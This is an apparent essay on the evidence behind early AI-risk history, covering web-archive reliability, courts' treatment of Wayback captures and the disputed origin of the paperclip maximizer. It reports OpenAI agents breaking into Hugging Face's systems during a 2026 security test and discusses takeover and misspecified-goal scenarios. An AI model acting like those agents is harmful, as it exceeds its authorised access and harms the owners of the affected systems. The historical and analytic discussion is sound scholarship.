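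Most of these changes had nothing to do with tampering. Archives add banners with current information, scripts give different results on each run, and the copy of an image closest in date to the page can change as the archive adds new captures. Because nearly nine pages in ten fail the test, a failure is hardly evidence of tampering. An unchanged hash is still informative, but few pages produce one. A hash of the raw main file alone should be far more stable, though Aturban and colleagues found that not every archive offers raw files and that some alter even those. Most archives publish neither their WARC files nor hashes of them, so outsiders cannot check the originals.

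Digital signatures and trusted timestamps add a named party who vouches for the file. An archive can sign a capture with a secret key, and anyone can later check that the bytes still match the signature. For a trusted timestamp, a separate organisation signs the file's hash together with the current time, without needing to see the file.

| Defence | What it proves | From what date | Who could still deceive the reader |
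|---|---|---|---|
| Same text in independent archives | Neither archive invented the text | The later of the two captures | The site's owner |
| Raw main file | The words are in the stored file and replay did not add them | The capture date, if the keeper is honest | The owner, the operator or an intruder |
| Hash kept outside the archive | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | The day of recording | Anyone who changed the file earlier |
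| Archive's signature | The holder of the archive's key vouched for these bytes | The day of signing, according to the signer | The owner, the operator or a thief with the key |
| Trusted timestamp | These bytes existed at the stamped time | The stamped time | Anyone who falsified the file earlier |

These defences work only against tampering that happens after someone applies them. A timestamp added in 2026 to a capture from 2003 proves that the file existed in 2026. It would expose any later tampering, which is useful if a dispute is likely to continue, but it cannot show whether anyone altered the file in the previous 23 years. To check that, a historian needs an older outside copy, such as a quotation in a book printed in 2005.

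Signatures and timestamps also can't prove that a file came from the website it names. An operator could fabricate a capture, sign it and have an honest organisation timestamp it the same day. The timestamp does limit how far the operator can backdate the capture, so it is most useful when made on the day of capture.

### An old essay and a new promise

Deliberate falsification is very unlikely for an obscure essay about AI risk that the Wayback Machine captured in 2003. Almost nobody then had a reason to deceive a crawler about such a page. Most essays of the time were plain text with no scripts, so most of the methods in the two studies would not work on them. Someone who wanted to falsify the capture today, perhaps to win an argument about priority, would have to alter the Archive's stored files, which seems like too much effort for so small a reward. I can't give a precise probability,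 but honest causes of error, such as wrong printed dates and later revisions, are certainly far more common.

Mailing-list copies from the same years need a little more care. Many are held by one person, who may have taken part in the arguments and could change a message as easily as Archive.today's operator changed a name. There is no evidence that anyone has done so with the Extropians list or SL4, and a forger would always risk a subscriber having kept the original message.

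Falsification is more plausible for a disputed statement on an AI company's site in 2026. The company has a motive if the statement could lose it a lawsuit or a contract, and it controls both the page and the server. The page probably depends on scripts. A rival or an angry former employee might also have a reason to forge a copy. Even so, a company that tampered with its captures would be taking a large risk for a small gain. Reporters and campaigners save such pages in several archives, often within hours, and being caught with code written to deceive an archive would hurt the company more than most statements could. Blocking the archives' crawlers is easier and legal, and a company can explain it as a defence against copying.

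The greater danger with a new statement may be a false accusation of forgery, since anyone embarrassed by a capture can now point to published proof that captures can be attacked. Someone who expects such a dispute can, on the day they read the page, save it in two archives run by different organisations, download the raw file and get a trusted timestamp for it. They should also ask somebody on another network to open the live page and save a copy, because only this step would catch an owner who shows the crawlers something different.

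## From "it was online" to "it was known"

A genuine, correctly dated capture proves that a text was at a public address on that date. A historian's claim that "people knew" about a danger of AI by then can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Online | The text was at a public address by the date | A capture, or an outside copy with a reliable date |
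| Findable | An interested stranger could have come across it | Links from other pages, a search-engine listing or an announcement |
| Read | A particular person read it | A reply, a quotation, a citation or that person's testimony |
| Believed | That person thought it was true | Their own words from the time, preferably matched by what they did |
| Established | People competent to judge accepted it on good evidence | Surveys, textbooks, standards or published tests |

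A later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. The private messages on the Extropians list before 1996 had many readers but were never on a public page, and a person can believe AI is dangerous without reading any of the pages that argue that it is.

### What the public could find

Patent law has the most developed rules for deciding what was public and when. A patent is a temporary monopoly on something new, so a challenger can use anything that was public before a certain date, called the critical date, to defeat it. The challenger does not have to prove that the inventor saw the earlier publication or that many people did.

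An American example is *Valve Corporation v. Ironburg Inventions Ltd* (2021), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. The video-game company Valve was challenging Ironburg's patents on game controllers with extra controls on the back. It relied on an online review, dated 20 October 2010, of a controller with two plastic paddles on the back. The earliest critical date was 22 May 2013. The court asked whether interested members of the relevant public could have found the review before then with "reasonable diligence".

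The court found overwhelming evidence that the public could reach the review. Simon Burgess, one of Ironburg's inventors, had given the reviewer a controller in the hope of publicity, and the review ended with details of where to buy one. The court counted this intention to reach the public as strong evidence of public access. A patent examiner had also found the review by 15 May 2013, in what he called a brief search, and the court reasoned that anybody else could have found it too.

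That last step is a little generous, since an examiner is a professional searcher. But he recorded the review's original address as well as its Wayback Machine address, and both worked when he looked. The working original address matters because the Wayback Machine has no full-text search. According to the Internet Archive, its site search finds only homepages, using words from the links that point to them. Someone who doesn't already know the address of an old essay, or of a site that leads to it, is therefore unlikely to find it there. An essay that left the live web in 2002 may have a good capture from 2001 and still have been almost impossible to find from 2002 onward.

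The European Patent Office (EPO) has a more specific test for web pages, which one of its boards of appeal set out in decision T 1553/06. The EPO's *3.2. Ways of making information available to the public* summarises it. A document counts as public if, before the critical date, people could find it with a public search engine using keywords related to the essence of its content, and it had stayed at its address long enough for a member of the public to have direct access. One person with no duty to keep the content secret is enough. A merely theoretical possibility of access is not enough.

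The early record of AI risk gives mixed results under these rules. Extropians list posts from before the summer of 1996 would probably fail, because members needed a poster's permission to pass a message to outsiders. Posts from that summer onward were on the open web, but the host told search engines not to index them, so they do not meet the keyword condition. They could still count as public, because anyone with the archive's address could read them, and the board described sufficient conditions without saying that every public document must meet them.

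American law would more readily treat messages to the lists as publications. The Federal Circuit has ruled that a post to a newsgroup, an early kind of public discussion forum, was a publication because its purpose was dialogue with the intended audience. A message sent in 1999 to a list that anyone could join has the same purpose. In Europe, a board held in T 2/09 that an email does not become public merely because it was sent over the internet. The public web copy therefore matters more there, and the historian has to show that it existed at the time.

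Links are usually the useful evidence of whether people could have found a personal home page. If a busy mailing list or a well-known site linked to the page before the date in question, an interested reader had a practical way to find it. If the only links came from the author's other pages, the reader first had to know about the author.

### How courts treat a capture

American courts have argued mostly about who must vouch for a capture before a judge or jury may consider it. Early rulings required sworn statements from both the Internet Archive and the owner of the archived site, according to the IP Intelligence Report's *Federal Circuit takes judicial notice of Wayback Machine evidence of prior art*. An owner on the opposing side has little reason to help, so this rule made captures hard to use.

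A federal appeals court in New York was more willing to admit archived pages in 2018. A jury had convicted Fabio Gasperini of breaking into computers after prosecutors showed it captures of websites registered in his name. The Archive's office manager had testified about how it collects pages and confirmed that the prosecution's screenshots matched the Archive's records. The court held that this testimony was enough to let the jury see the captures. It distinguished a 2009 case in which it had upheld the exclusion of captures that came with no such testimony.

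The court accepted the captures as evidence, but Gasperini was free to cross-examine the office manager about the Archive's reliability, and the jury could give the captures as much or as little weight as it liked. Project Liberty (2024), in a newsletter that the Internet Archive reposted on its blog, correctly reports that the court accepted captures as legitimate evidence, but overstates the ruling by calling an archived page with a time stamp "unimpeachable evidence".

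In the controller case, the Federal Circuit went further and agreed with trial courts that had taken judicial notice of archived pages. Judicial notice means accepting a fact without proof because it comes from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. The court hardly needed to do this, since it also had Burgess's testimony and two examiners' findings. The capture is timestamped 22 October 2010, at 21:51, two days after the date the court accepted, which comes from the review. That gap makes no difference when the critical date is in 2013, but it could decide a dispute between two people who published in the same week.

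In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Incorporated* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected that shortcut. A company had won an online auction for a large housing module with a $177,500 bid, then refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited its liability to 20 percent of the bid, or $35,500. The trial judge had accepted a printout of the terms and taken judicial notice of the Wayback Machine's copy.

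The appeals court reversed on both points. An employee of the auction house had vouched for the printout, but the terms were on another company's website, which she did not know well, and she had needed a colleague's help to find them. Nobody had vouched for the archived copy. The judges held that a private archive is not a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". They read the controller case narrowly, as allowing judicial notice to date an exhibit that other evidence had already authenticated. The Federal Circuit had endorsed the trial courts' practice more broadly than that, so the two courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit's position is stronger. Most captures are accurate, but the known attacks on replay give a party reasonable grounds to question one, and a statement from the Archive costs little.

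The boards of appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) give each piece of evidence the weight they think it deserves. An early decision had demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt for internet publications. In T 286/10, which concerned a newspaper's website and its copy in the Internet Archive, the board instead applied the ordinary standard, the balance of probabilities. It also held that a general complaint about the unreliability of digital libraries does not cast doubt on a capture date, as the EPO's *4.2. Probative value of evidence on a case-by-case basis* reports. Anyone who disputes the date has to identify a problem with that particular capture.

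The standard is stricter than its name suggests. Under the guidelines quoted in the EPO's *3.2.3 Internet disclosures*, examiners must be convinced that a publication date is correct, not merely probable. In another decision on the same page, a board accepted the date stamp in a Wayback Machine address as sufficiently certain unless somebody proved otherwise. Another board ruled that a date reported by Google is inherently unsuitable as evidence of when a document was published, since nobody outside the company knows how Google produces it. Many people rely on such dates when they look for the first use of a phrase about AI by restricting a Google search to a range of years.

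A historian's position is closer to the EPO's than to an American trial judge's, because no rule excludes evidence and the historian only has to decide how much each piece is worth. Of the four cases, T 286/10 is therefore the most sensible model. It puts the burden on a critic to name a specific fault, such as a missing file that somebody supplied later.

### What the Archive vouches for

Litigants who need a witness usually get an affidavit, a written statement, from the Internet Archive. The Internet Archive says it did not design the Wayback Machine expressly for legal use. Its 2013 policy asked people to try judicial notice or an agreement with the other side before requesting an affidavit, which cost $250 plus $20 for each address.

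In the standard affidavit, an employee describes how the crawlers work and how to read the date in an archived address, and swears that the attached printouts are true copies of the Archive's records. The employee also warns that the date applies to the main file and not to the images, which may have come from other days. The affidavit does not cover who wrote the page, when the author posted it, whether its contents are true or whether anybody visited it. According to the Archive's guidance for lawyers, the party using the printout still has to persuade the court about which pages were online at the time.

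Cross-examination does not add much. In a 2019 patent dispute between the drug companies Mylan and Biogen, a lawyer questioned an Archive employee, Mr Butler, about an affidavit he had submitted. According to the transcript, *Exhibit 2129*, he had prepared by looking over the affidavit and thinking back over earlier testimony on the subject, and had reviewed no other documents. That was proper, because he was there to describe a system. But nobody should expect such a witness to remember an individual page, and an affidavit about a home page from 2001 would not show whether Bostrom or Hibbard had ever seen that page.

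### Who read it

The auction case also depended on whether somebody had read a page. Warren Davie, the winning bidder, testified that he had read the 20 percent limit on the auction house's website beforehand. The auction house's office manager testified that the terms could be seen only by clicking through to the other company's site, and Davie had bid by telephone. He may have clicked through and forgotten the change of site. Even a perfect capture of the terms would have shown only what he could have read. The only evidence that he did read them would still have been his own testimony, and he had $142,000 at stake.

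A reply is much better evidence because the reader writes it at the time, usually with no later dispute in mind. When Hibbard answered Yudkowsky in December 2002, he quoted the message line by line, so he had clearly read it. Delivery is weaker evidence. Every subscriber to the Extropians list received every message, but some lists carried dozens a day and people skipped most of them.

Occasionally a capture is evidence that someone read the page. Most captures come from crawlers, but anybody can save a page by hand. Project Liberty describes a case from 2014, when Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over Ukraine. Someone found an obscure blog post in which a separatist leader boasted of shooting down a plane, and saved it to the Wayback Machine before it disappeared. That capture shows that at least one person outside the author's circle had found the post and understood that it mattered.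 Archivists can sometimes tell a manual capture from a crawler's, but nobody was saving pages this way in the 1990s.

Similar wording is weaker evidence than a quotation, because two people can think of the same argument independently. It is stronger when the shared detail is one that few writers would come up with on their own. Suppose a historian gives a 20 percent chance that one writer had read another's page, and both make the general point that a machine smarter than people might not care about them. If a writer who had read the page would make this point half the time, and one who had not would make it a quarter of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 33 percent. Now suppose they share an odd detail, such as the same wrong section number. If a writer who had read the page would still include it half the time, but one who had not would include it only once in 200 times,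 the probability rises to 96 percent.

Most early arguments about AI risk are general. Anyone who accepts that a machine could become far more intelligent than people, and that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, can quickly work out the danger on their own. Similarity between two such texts is therefore poor evidence that one writer had read the other.

### What somebody believed

Yudkowsky's early views are a good test of how far texts with known dates can establish what someone believed, because he described those views both at the time and later, and the two descriptions look inconsistent.

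On 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians list about what would happen to people once superhuman minds, which members called Powers, existed. He called their treatment of us "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and added that he just didn't know. On 29 December 2004, in a message to SL4, he asked whether he would have been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) if people on the Extropians list had not argued with him about it, and answered that he would have been.

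The two statements conflict when read in isolation, because someone who thinks benevolence is inevitable should not expect a coin toss. A reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of him. Reading the full messages removes most of the conflict.

In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky replies to a suggestion that a Power might keep humanity alive out of altruism. He says that if killing off its makers would frighten other civilisations out of creating Powers of their own, it would be logical for a Power to spend a tiny share of resources on keeping humans running. If that reason failed, he writes, then "morally speaking" the universe would be better off without the arrangement. He is unsure whether the right course of action includes humanity, but he does not seem to doubt that the Powers would take it. Somebody can believe that superintelligences are bound to be good and still believe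 that a good one might let humanity end.

That reading fits his account of his mistake. In 2004 he recalled that his parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of people, and in defending the opposite view he applied it to machines too. A person can wrongly believe that intelligence brings morality with it while being quite unsure what morality requires.

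His conduct at the time supports the same conclusion. Later in the 1999 message, he estimated that a good outcome from the coin toss was ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined, which is an argument for going ahead. The next year he co-founded an institute to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Someone who thought the main danger was a badly built machine would more likely have spent the money on building it well, as he later did.

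Some of the difficulty remains, because "earlier in my life" has no date and may refer to a time before 1999 or to the months after it. People's memories of their old opinions also tend to be simpler and more uniform than the opinions were. "Inevitable benevolence" simplifies a view that included a fair chance of everybody's death, which most readers would not call benevolent. Where the two messages differ, the 1999 one should count for more on what he thought then. It comes from the archive whose pages date from November 2002, so nobody writing in 2004 influenced it. The later message is more useful on why he thought it, because he could not see the mistake in 1999.

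Even the 1999 message may not include everything he believed. In his signature, he warned that, unless otherwise specified, he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew. The same is true of most public statements, though few people say so.

By March 1999, Yudkowsky had certainly considered that superhuman AI might kill everyone, and he gave it a probability that would alarm most people. He did not yet think of it as an engineering failure that careful designers could prevent. Writing only that he "knew of the risk in 1999" would now suggest that he already held this later view.

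Bostrom wrote to the same thread two days later. Another member, Billy Brown, had argued that the arrival of superhuman AI was unlikely to be bad for people, because the AI would soon move on to more exotic technology and would not care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't care, and wrote that if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, "unless we have been wise enough to make sure that ..."

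This is much closer to the modern argument than Yudkowsky's message. The machine needs no malice, since a slight advantage is reason enough, and people apply the remedy to the machine beforehand. Bostrom quoted Brown's paragraph, so he had read it. His message does not show how likely he thought the danger was, because the sentence is conditional on Brown's scenario of a machine that very quickly becomes a Power by itself, which he may have thought improbable.

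Yudkowsky very probably read Bostrom's message, since he was active in the thread, which was about his own plans for AI. But that doesn't show that he learned the point from Bostrom. If the message did change his mind, the change was slow, because in 2000 he was still trying to speed up the development of superhuman AI.

### What a text meant

Some disputes continue even when everybody has the same texts and accepts their dates. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI progress, argued on LessWrong that before large language models existed, writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had thought it very hard to obtain a function that reliably separates good outcomes from bad ones by human standards. Because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already judge everyday cases about as well as a sensible person, Barnett concluded that obtaining such a function had turned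 out easier than they had expected, and that they should say so.

His evidence came from public texts. In a talk published in 2017, Nate Soares of the institute imagined a magic broom ordered to fill a cauldron and showed how each attempt to write down the goal goes wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. If a man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, the building may explode and throw her out.

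Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had confused knowing what people want with wanting it too, and that an AI can do the first without the second. He said the institute's concern had always been how to make an AI want what humans value, and that an AI's knowledge of those values solves only a small part of that problem. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, published a LessWrong essay titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which is good evidence that the institute's staff drew the distinction ten years before the dispute.

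Barnett answered that he had never accused them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and his post did say that he wasn't accusing them of this. His point was about a function that engineers can consult and use, not just knowledge inside a machine. A year later he wrote that he had not changed his mind but had worded the post too carelessly, and he gave a clearer version that he said was not identical to the original. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong had expected designers to give an AI a definite goal with subtle flaws, and had expected the AI to pursue it literally. Today's language models usually do what the user meant. Yudkowsky has since added a note to his 2007 essay complaining that people misrepresent it.

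Captures cannot settle the disagreement over which problem the examples illustrated, because nobody disputes the wording or dates of the texts. Comments that readers wrote at the time are evidence of how they understood an author, which may differ from what he intended. Comments from before 2020 are particularly valuable, because nobody then knew how language models would behave or had a stake in the answer.

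On the evidence, Yudkowsky is right that the institute did not predict that a superintelligence would fail to understand human wishes. Barnett is also right that the best-known examples dwell on how hard it is to state a goal, and that a reader in 2015 could reasonably have taken that to be a large part of the problem. Neither man's reading of the old texts settles whether we can infer much about far more capable models from the good behaviour of present ones.

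### When a danger counts as established

Patent law also separates what was publicly available from what everyone in a field knew. A fact in one obscure document is public, but an expert might never have come across it. Common general knowledge is what an ordinary expert can be expected to know, and proving it takes better evidence than proving that something was public. In one case in the EPO's *3.2.3 Internet disclosures*, an opponent offered Wikipedia extracts as proof of common general knowledge. The board refused them because it could not assess their reliability or had no evidence that they were public before the filing date.

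The same caution applies to AI risk. The 1999 messages prove that a few people on one list discussed the danger. They also show that the idea was far from accepted, since Brown, an interested and well-informed member, thought it made no sense. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had any experiments to cite, and both were reasoning about machines that nobody knew how to build.

A survey can show what a field thought on a particular date, which no number of archived essays can. In 2016, a team led by Katja Grace asked machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. This is good evidence that many specialists took the danger seriously by then but did not think disaster was the likely result.

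### What companies knew in private

A company's public pages show what it chose to tell people. Lawsuits sometimes reveal what its leaders wrote to each other. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, revealed such messages from 2015 to 2018.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, released in the litigation, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The blog post alone shows that Altman knew of the danger. The email does not repeat the warning, but it shows that the prospect of a rival building the technology was part of the reason for starting OpenAI.

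When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In another email, sent on 2 January 2016, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI itself published the exchange in March 2024, a few days after Musk first sued, to show that he had agreed.

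Sutskever was responding to Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?*, published on 17 December 2015. Alexander had warned that publishing AI methods could help a reckless group build a dangerous AI first. The email shows that Sutskever read this argument within sixteen days of its publication and accepted much of it. An archived copy of the post would have shown only that it was available to him.

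In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the company structure under discussion could give him sole control over a human-level AI. OpenAI's public pages at the time showed no sign of the disagreement. A historian working only from archived pages could reasonably have concluded that the founders agreed on who should control the technology.

Emails are also imperfect evidence. Musk and OpenAI each released the messages that helped their case, and OpenAI redacted parts of those it published. People also write to persuade their colleagues, so a private statement may not be sincere. It is still usually better evidence of belief than a press release, since the writer did not expect the public to read it.

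California's suit against OpenAI instead alleges that an attack by the company's AI agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In July 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state sued on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that month in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards".

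A harm is foreseeable if a reasonably careful company in OpenAI's position would have expected something like it. Showing this doesn't require proof that any particular employee had read a particular warning, so public pages are more useful here than they would be for proving what somebody knew. Dated research papers, reports of earlier incidents and the company's own safety documents could all show what a careful developer should have anticipated by July 2026. OpenAI's internal messages would be better evidence if the state wanted to show that its managers did anticipate the attack.

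### Before the web

The Wayback Machine has nothing from before 1996, so evidence of the earliest warnings about intelligent machines has to come from print. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong under his username, goes back to an 1863 article by Samuel Butler. It quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage we would have to expect machines to take control. It also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that machines designing better machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. By 1970 Good wanted an association to study the matter and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

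Print makes some of these steps easier. A journal issue has a publication date that the author did not choose alone, and libraries hold many copies that nobody can revise all at once. A web capture of a scanned article dates only the scan. A printed date can also mislead, though. Turing gave his talk in 1951, but the text was printed only after he died in 1954, so 1951 is too early a date for anyone who did not hear him.

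The list of early warnings also keeps growing. A comment under the timeline soon added a 1951 passage in which Good suggested that a machine would overtake people at about the point when it could do its own programming. The passage is eight years older than the timeline's first entry for him. So even in print, failing to find an earlier example may mean only that nobody has yet looked in the right place.

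Printed sources, too, sometimes provide good evidence that a work was read. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. A few months later the same journal published a refutation by Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program and had plainly read Wiener with care.

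## Who first wrote of the paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It destroys humanity without malice. It does so because people might try to stop it and because their bodies and their planet are raw material.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom each used the example in 2003, and the LessWrong Wiki has credited first Bostrom, then both men, then Yudkowsky. An older version of the wiki's entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, says the object is dull because hardly anyone would build a machine to maximize paperclips, and because paperclips arouse none of the feelings that a cure for cancer would.

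### Four ways of being first

The first person to think of an idea may not be the first to write it down, publish it or spread it. Natural selection is a well-documented example. Patrick Matthew published the gist of it in 1831, in a book on timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed. Charles Darwin thought of it around 1838 and wrote a sketch in 1842, but published nothing on it until 1858, after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the same theory. Darwin's 1859 book then spread it.

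Wallace had worked out the theory independently. In such cases, dates show only who had the idea first. They matter much more when one person may have taken the idea from the other.

An archived message dates only the publishing, since its author may have had the idea for years.

### The two texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion. He expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems "stupid" to us only because we judge it with our full set of moral values.

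He did not explain the example or how a machine might come to pursue paperclips. Elsewhere in the thread he reportedly pointed to AIXI-tl, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a reward-seeking agent with limited computing time, as a system that would be extremely effective and permanently hostile.

Bostrom used paperclips twice in his conference paper. In a passage on how machines need not have human motives, he wrote that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake in designing" a superintelligence's goal system, which could lead it to turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

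The conference ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003 in Baden-Baden, Germany, and Bostrom listed the paper on his home page between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky's message was sent 139 days before the conference began.

Bostrom describes the current web text as a "slightly revised version" of pages 12 to 17 in the printed proceedings. An older PDF has both paperclip passages in the same words, but it probably comes from the same manuscript. The printed paper very likely included the example too, because the later passage refers back to "the earlier example", so removing one would have meant rewriting the other. A library copy of the proceedings would show whether it did.

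### What the example was meant to show

In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky said the example was about people failing completely to control what a superintelligence wants. In his version, nobody mentions paperclips to the machine. It ends up with preferences that look random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy them happens to be "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip".

Bostrom's version, in which the programmers set the wrong goal, is closer to this than people usually suggest, because his programmers do not ask for paperclips either. He wrote that their mistake could *result* in a machine with that goal, so they may have wanted something else entirely. The familiar story, in which people want paperclips and the machine obeys too well, is closer to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximizing paperclip production.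 In the 2003 paper, his warning to be careful what we wish for follows a different example, a "false utopia" that people would choose now and in which they would lose something essential.

The March message does little to support Yudkowsky's later account. The word "manufacturing" suggests ordinary paperclips, and he did not say where the goal came from, so the sentence could describe a goal that somebody typed in as well as one that nobody chose. His point that the goal looks stupid only by human standards is nearly the same as the one in Bostrom's passage on arbitrary goals.

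Yudkowsky's next known use of the example was also literal. In an exchange on SL4 in February 2004, he argued that a mind spread across great distances could stay united if all its parts wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Keith Henson, another member, suggested that such a machine might start thinking about what paper clips are for, and switch to plastic ones, report covers or magnetic storage. "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Yudkowsky replied. He added that anyone who wanted something besides paperclips should not build a "paperclip optimization process". This sounds more like advice about choosing a goal than a warning that the machine might end up with a different one.

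He also defined the term literally in a later reference entry, written with others. According to Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, adds up how long every paperclip lasts:

*U* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the number of seconds for which the first paperclip exists, and so on for all *n* paperclips that ever exist. Two paperclips that each last a year together count as much as one that lasts two years. The definition doesn't specify how the agent came to have this function, so Bostrom's machine and the one in the tweet could both qualify.

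Yudkowsky may still remember correctly what he had in mind. He could have been thinking of a goal that emerged by accident and mentioned only the result, but a reader of the list in March 2003 could not have learned that from the message.

### The case for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has the earliest dated public use that anyone has reported, and he has tentatively claimed the example as his own. On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said, "As far as I know, it's me." He explained that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". But searching the list cannot rule out a draft on Bostrom's computer or a conversation between the two men.

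In February 2023 he offered $200 for the message in which he first described losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". He thought he had sent it to the Extropians list or SL4. Evidently he had either forgotten the March message or did not consider it the original. Nobody seems to have claimed the money publicly.

If the message is in either public archive and contains the word "paperclips", it should be easy to find. Anyone can now search the old Extropians messages through *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, and the gap in that collection comes after March 2003, so it does not affect earlier messages. The lack of a winner is therefore moderately good evidence that neither archive contains such a message. A language model's search of both archives also found nothing earlier, but it missed the February 2004 exchange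 on SL4, so this adds little evidence.

Yudkowsky may still be right. He could have written "paper clips" as two words, as Henson did, and a search for the single word would miss it. He could also have used another list, a chat channel or private email.

Alternatively, he may have merged his memories of two messages over twenty years. In May 2003, two months after the paperclip message, he wrote to SL4 about a machine that fills the world with tiny manufactured objects, though not paperclips. This is a guess, and finding the message he described would refute it.

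### The case for Bostrom

Bostrom may have finished his paper months before he presented it. If he was equally likely to have finished it on any day between 1 January 2003 and the start of the conference, there is a one in three chance that he finished before 11 March. The chance is higher if he could have finished it in 2002.

His reference list dates Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, two years too late. People who cite a web page without an obvious date often give the year they read it, so he probably compiled the list in 2003. If so, he didn't finish the paper in 2002, but he could have finished it in January or February 2003.

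He may also have used the example in an earlier text. The stray copy of his home page, which dates from 10 March 2003 or later, links to the draft "Ethics for Intelligent Machines: A Proposal". If that draft was online by early March and mentioned paperclips, Yudkowsky could have read it before writing to the list.

The tone of Yudkowsky's message is weak evidence for this at best. He mentioned the paperclips in passing, as if his readers already knew the example, but the phrase needs no introduction, since readers know what a paperclip is and can see that an infinite number of them would be pointless. People also tend to be casual about an example when they first use it, because they don't know it will become famous. Even if the tone suggests an earlier source, that source could be a lost message by Yudkowsky himself or something a third person said.

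### Did one get it from the other?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work. Both had posted in the same Extropians thread in 1999, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on the AI-box experiment and the design of friendly AI, but it credits nobody for the paperclip example.

The missing credit is weak evidence that Bostrom did not take the example from Yudkowsky. Suppose that before checking the references we put the chance that he borrowed it at 50 percent. Suppose also that a writer who borrowed a passing example from a mailing list would fail to credit it 60 percent of the time. The missing credit then lowers the chance only to about 38 percent.

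However, both men chose the same object within five months of each other, which is some evidence of a connection. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance, before anyone compared the texts, that they shared a source or that one had heard the example from the other. Suppose also that someone who had heard it would use paperclips half the time. If one writer in 20 would choose paperclips unprompted, the match raises the chance of a connection to 71 percent. If one in five would, because paperclips are an obvious example of a trivial product, the chance rises only to 38 percent.

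Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the calculation could not show who influenced whom. The different lessons they drew are poor evidence for or against independent invention, because people often borrow an example to make their own point. A language model's report treated the difference as a sign of independent invention.

### Mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky's tiny objects of May 2003 came from his argument with Hibbard. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky later quoted the proposal in *Magical Categories* (2008).

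On 29 May 2003, he objected that "euphoride", apparently a drug that makes people blissful, would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, and by then it would be too late.

Hibbard answered the next morning, quoting the objection. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which human happiness meant family, food, freedom and friends. A baby, he said, first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later learns to value much more about her. He wrote that he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". Hibbard had no reason to invent a vivid argument against himself, so the quotation is good evidence of what Yudkowsky wrote.

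The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated his draft chapter on AI risk. It used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. On 5 June, Hibbard made three complaints:

- Yudkowsky had tied the proposal to a US Army experiment with neural networks, which Hibbard had never suggested using.
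- He had assumed a machine that could not make distinctions that are trivial for people.
- He had ignored Hibbard's 2004 paper, in which the machine keeps learning from people what counts as happiness.

Hibbard (2006) made the complaint about intelligence more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*, objecting that Yudkowsky's machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

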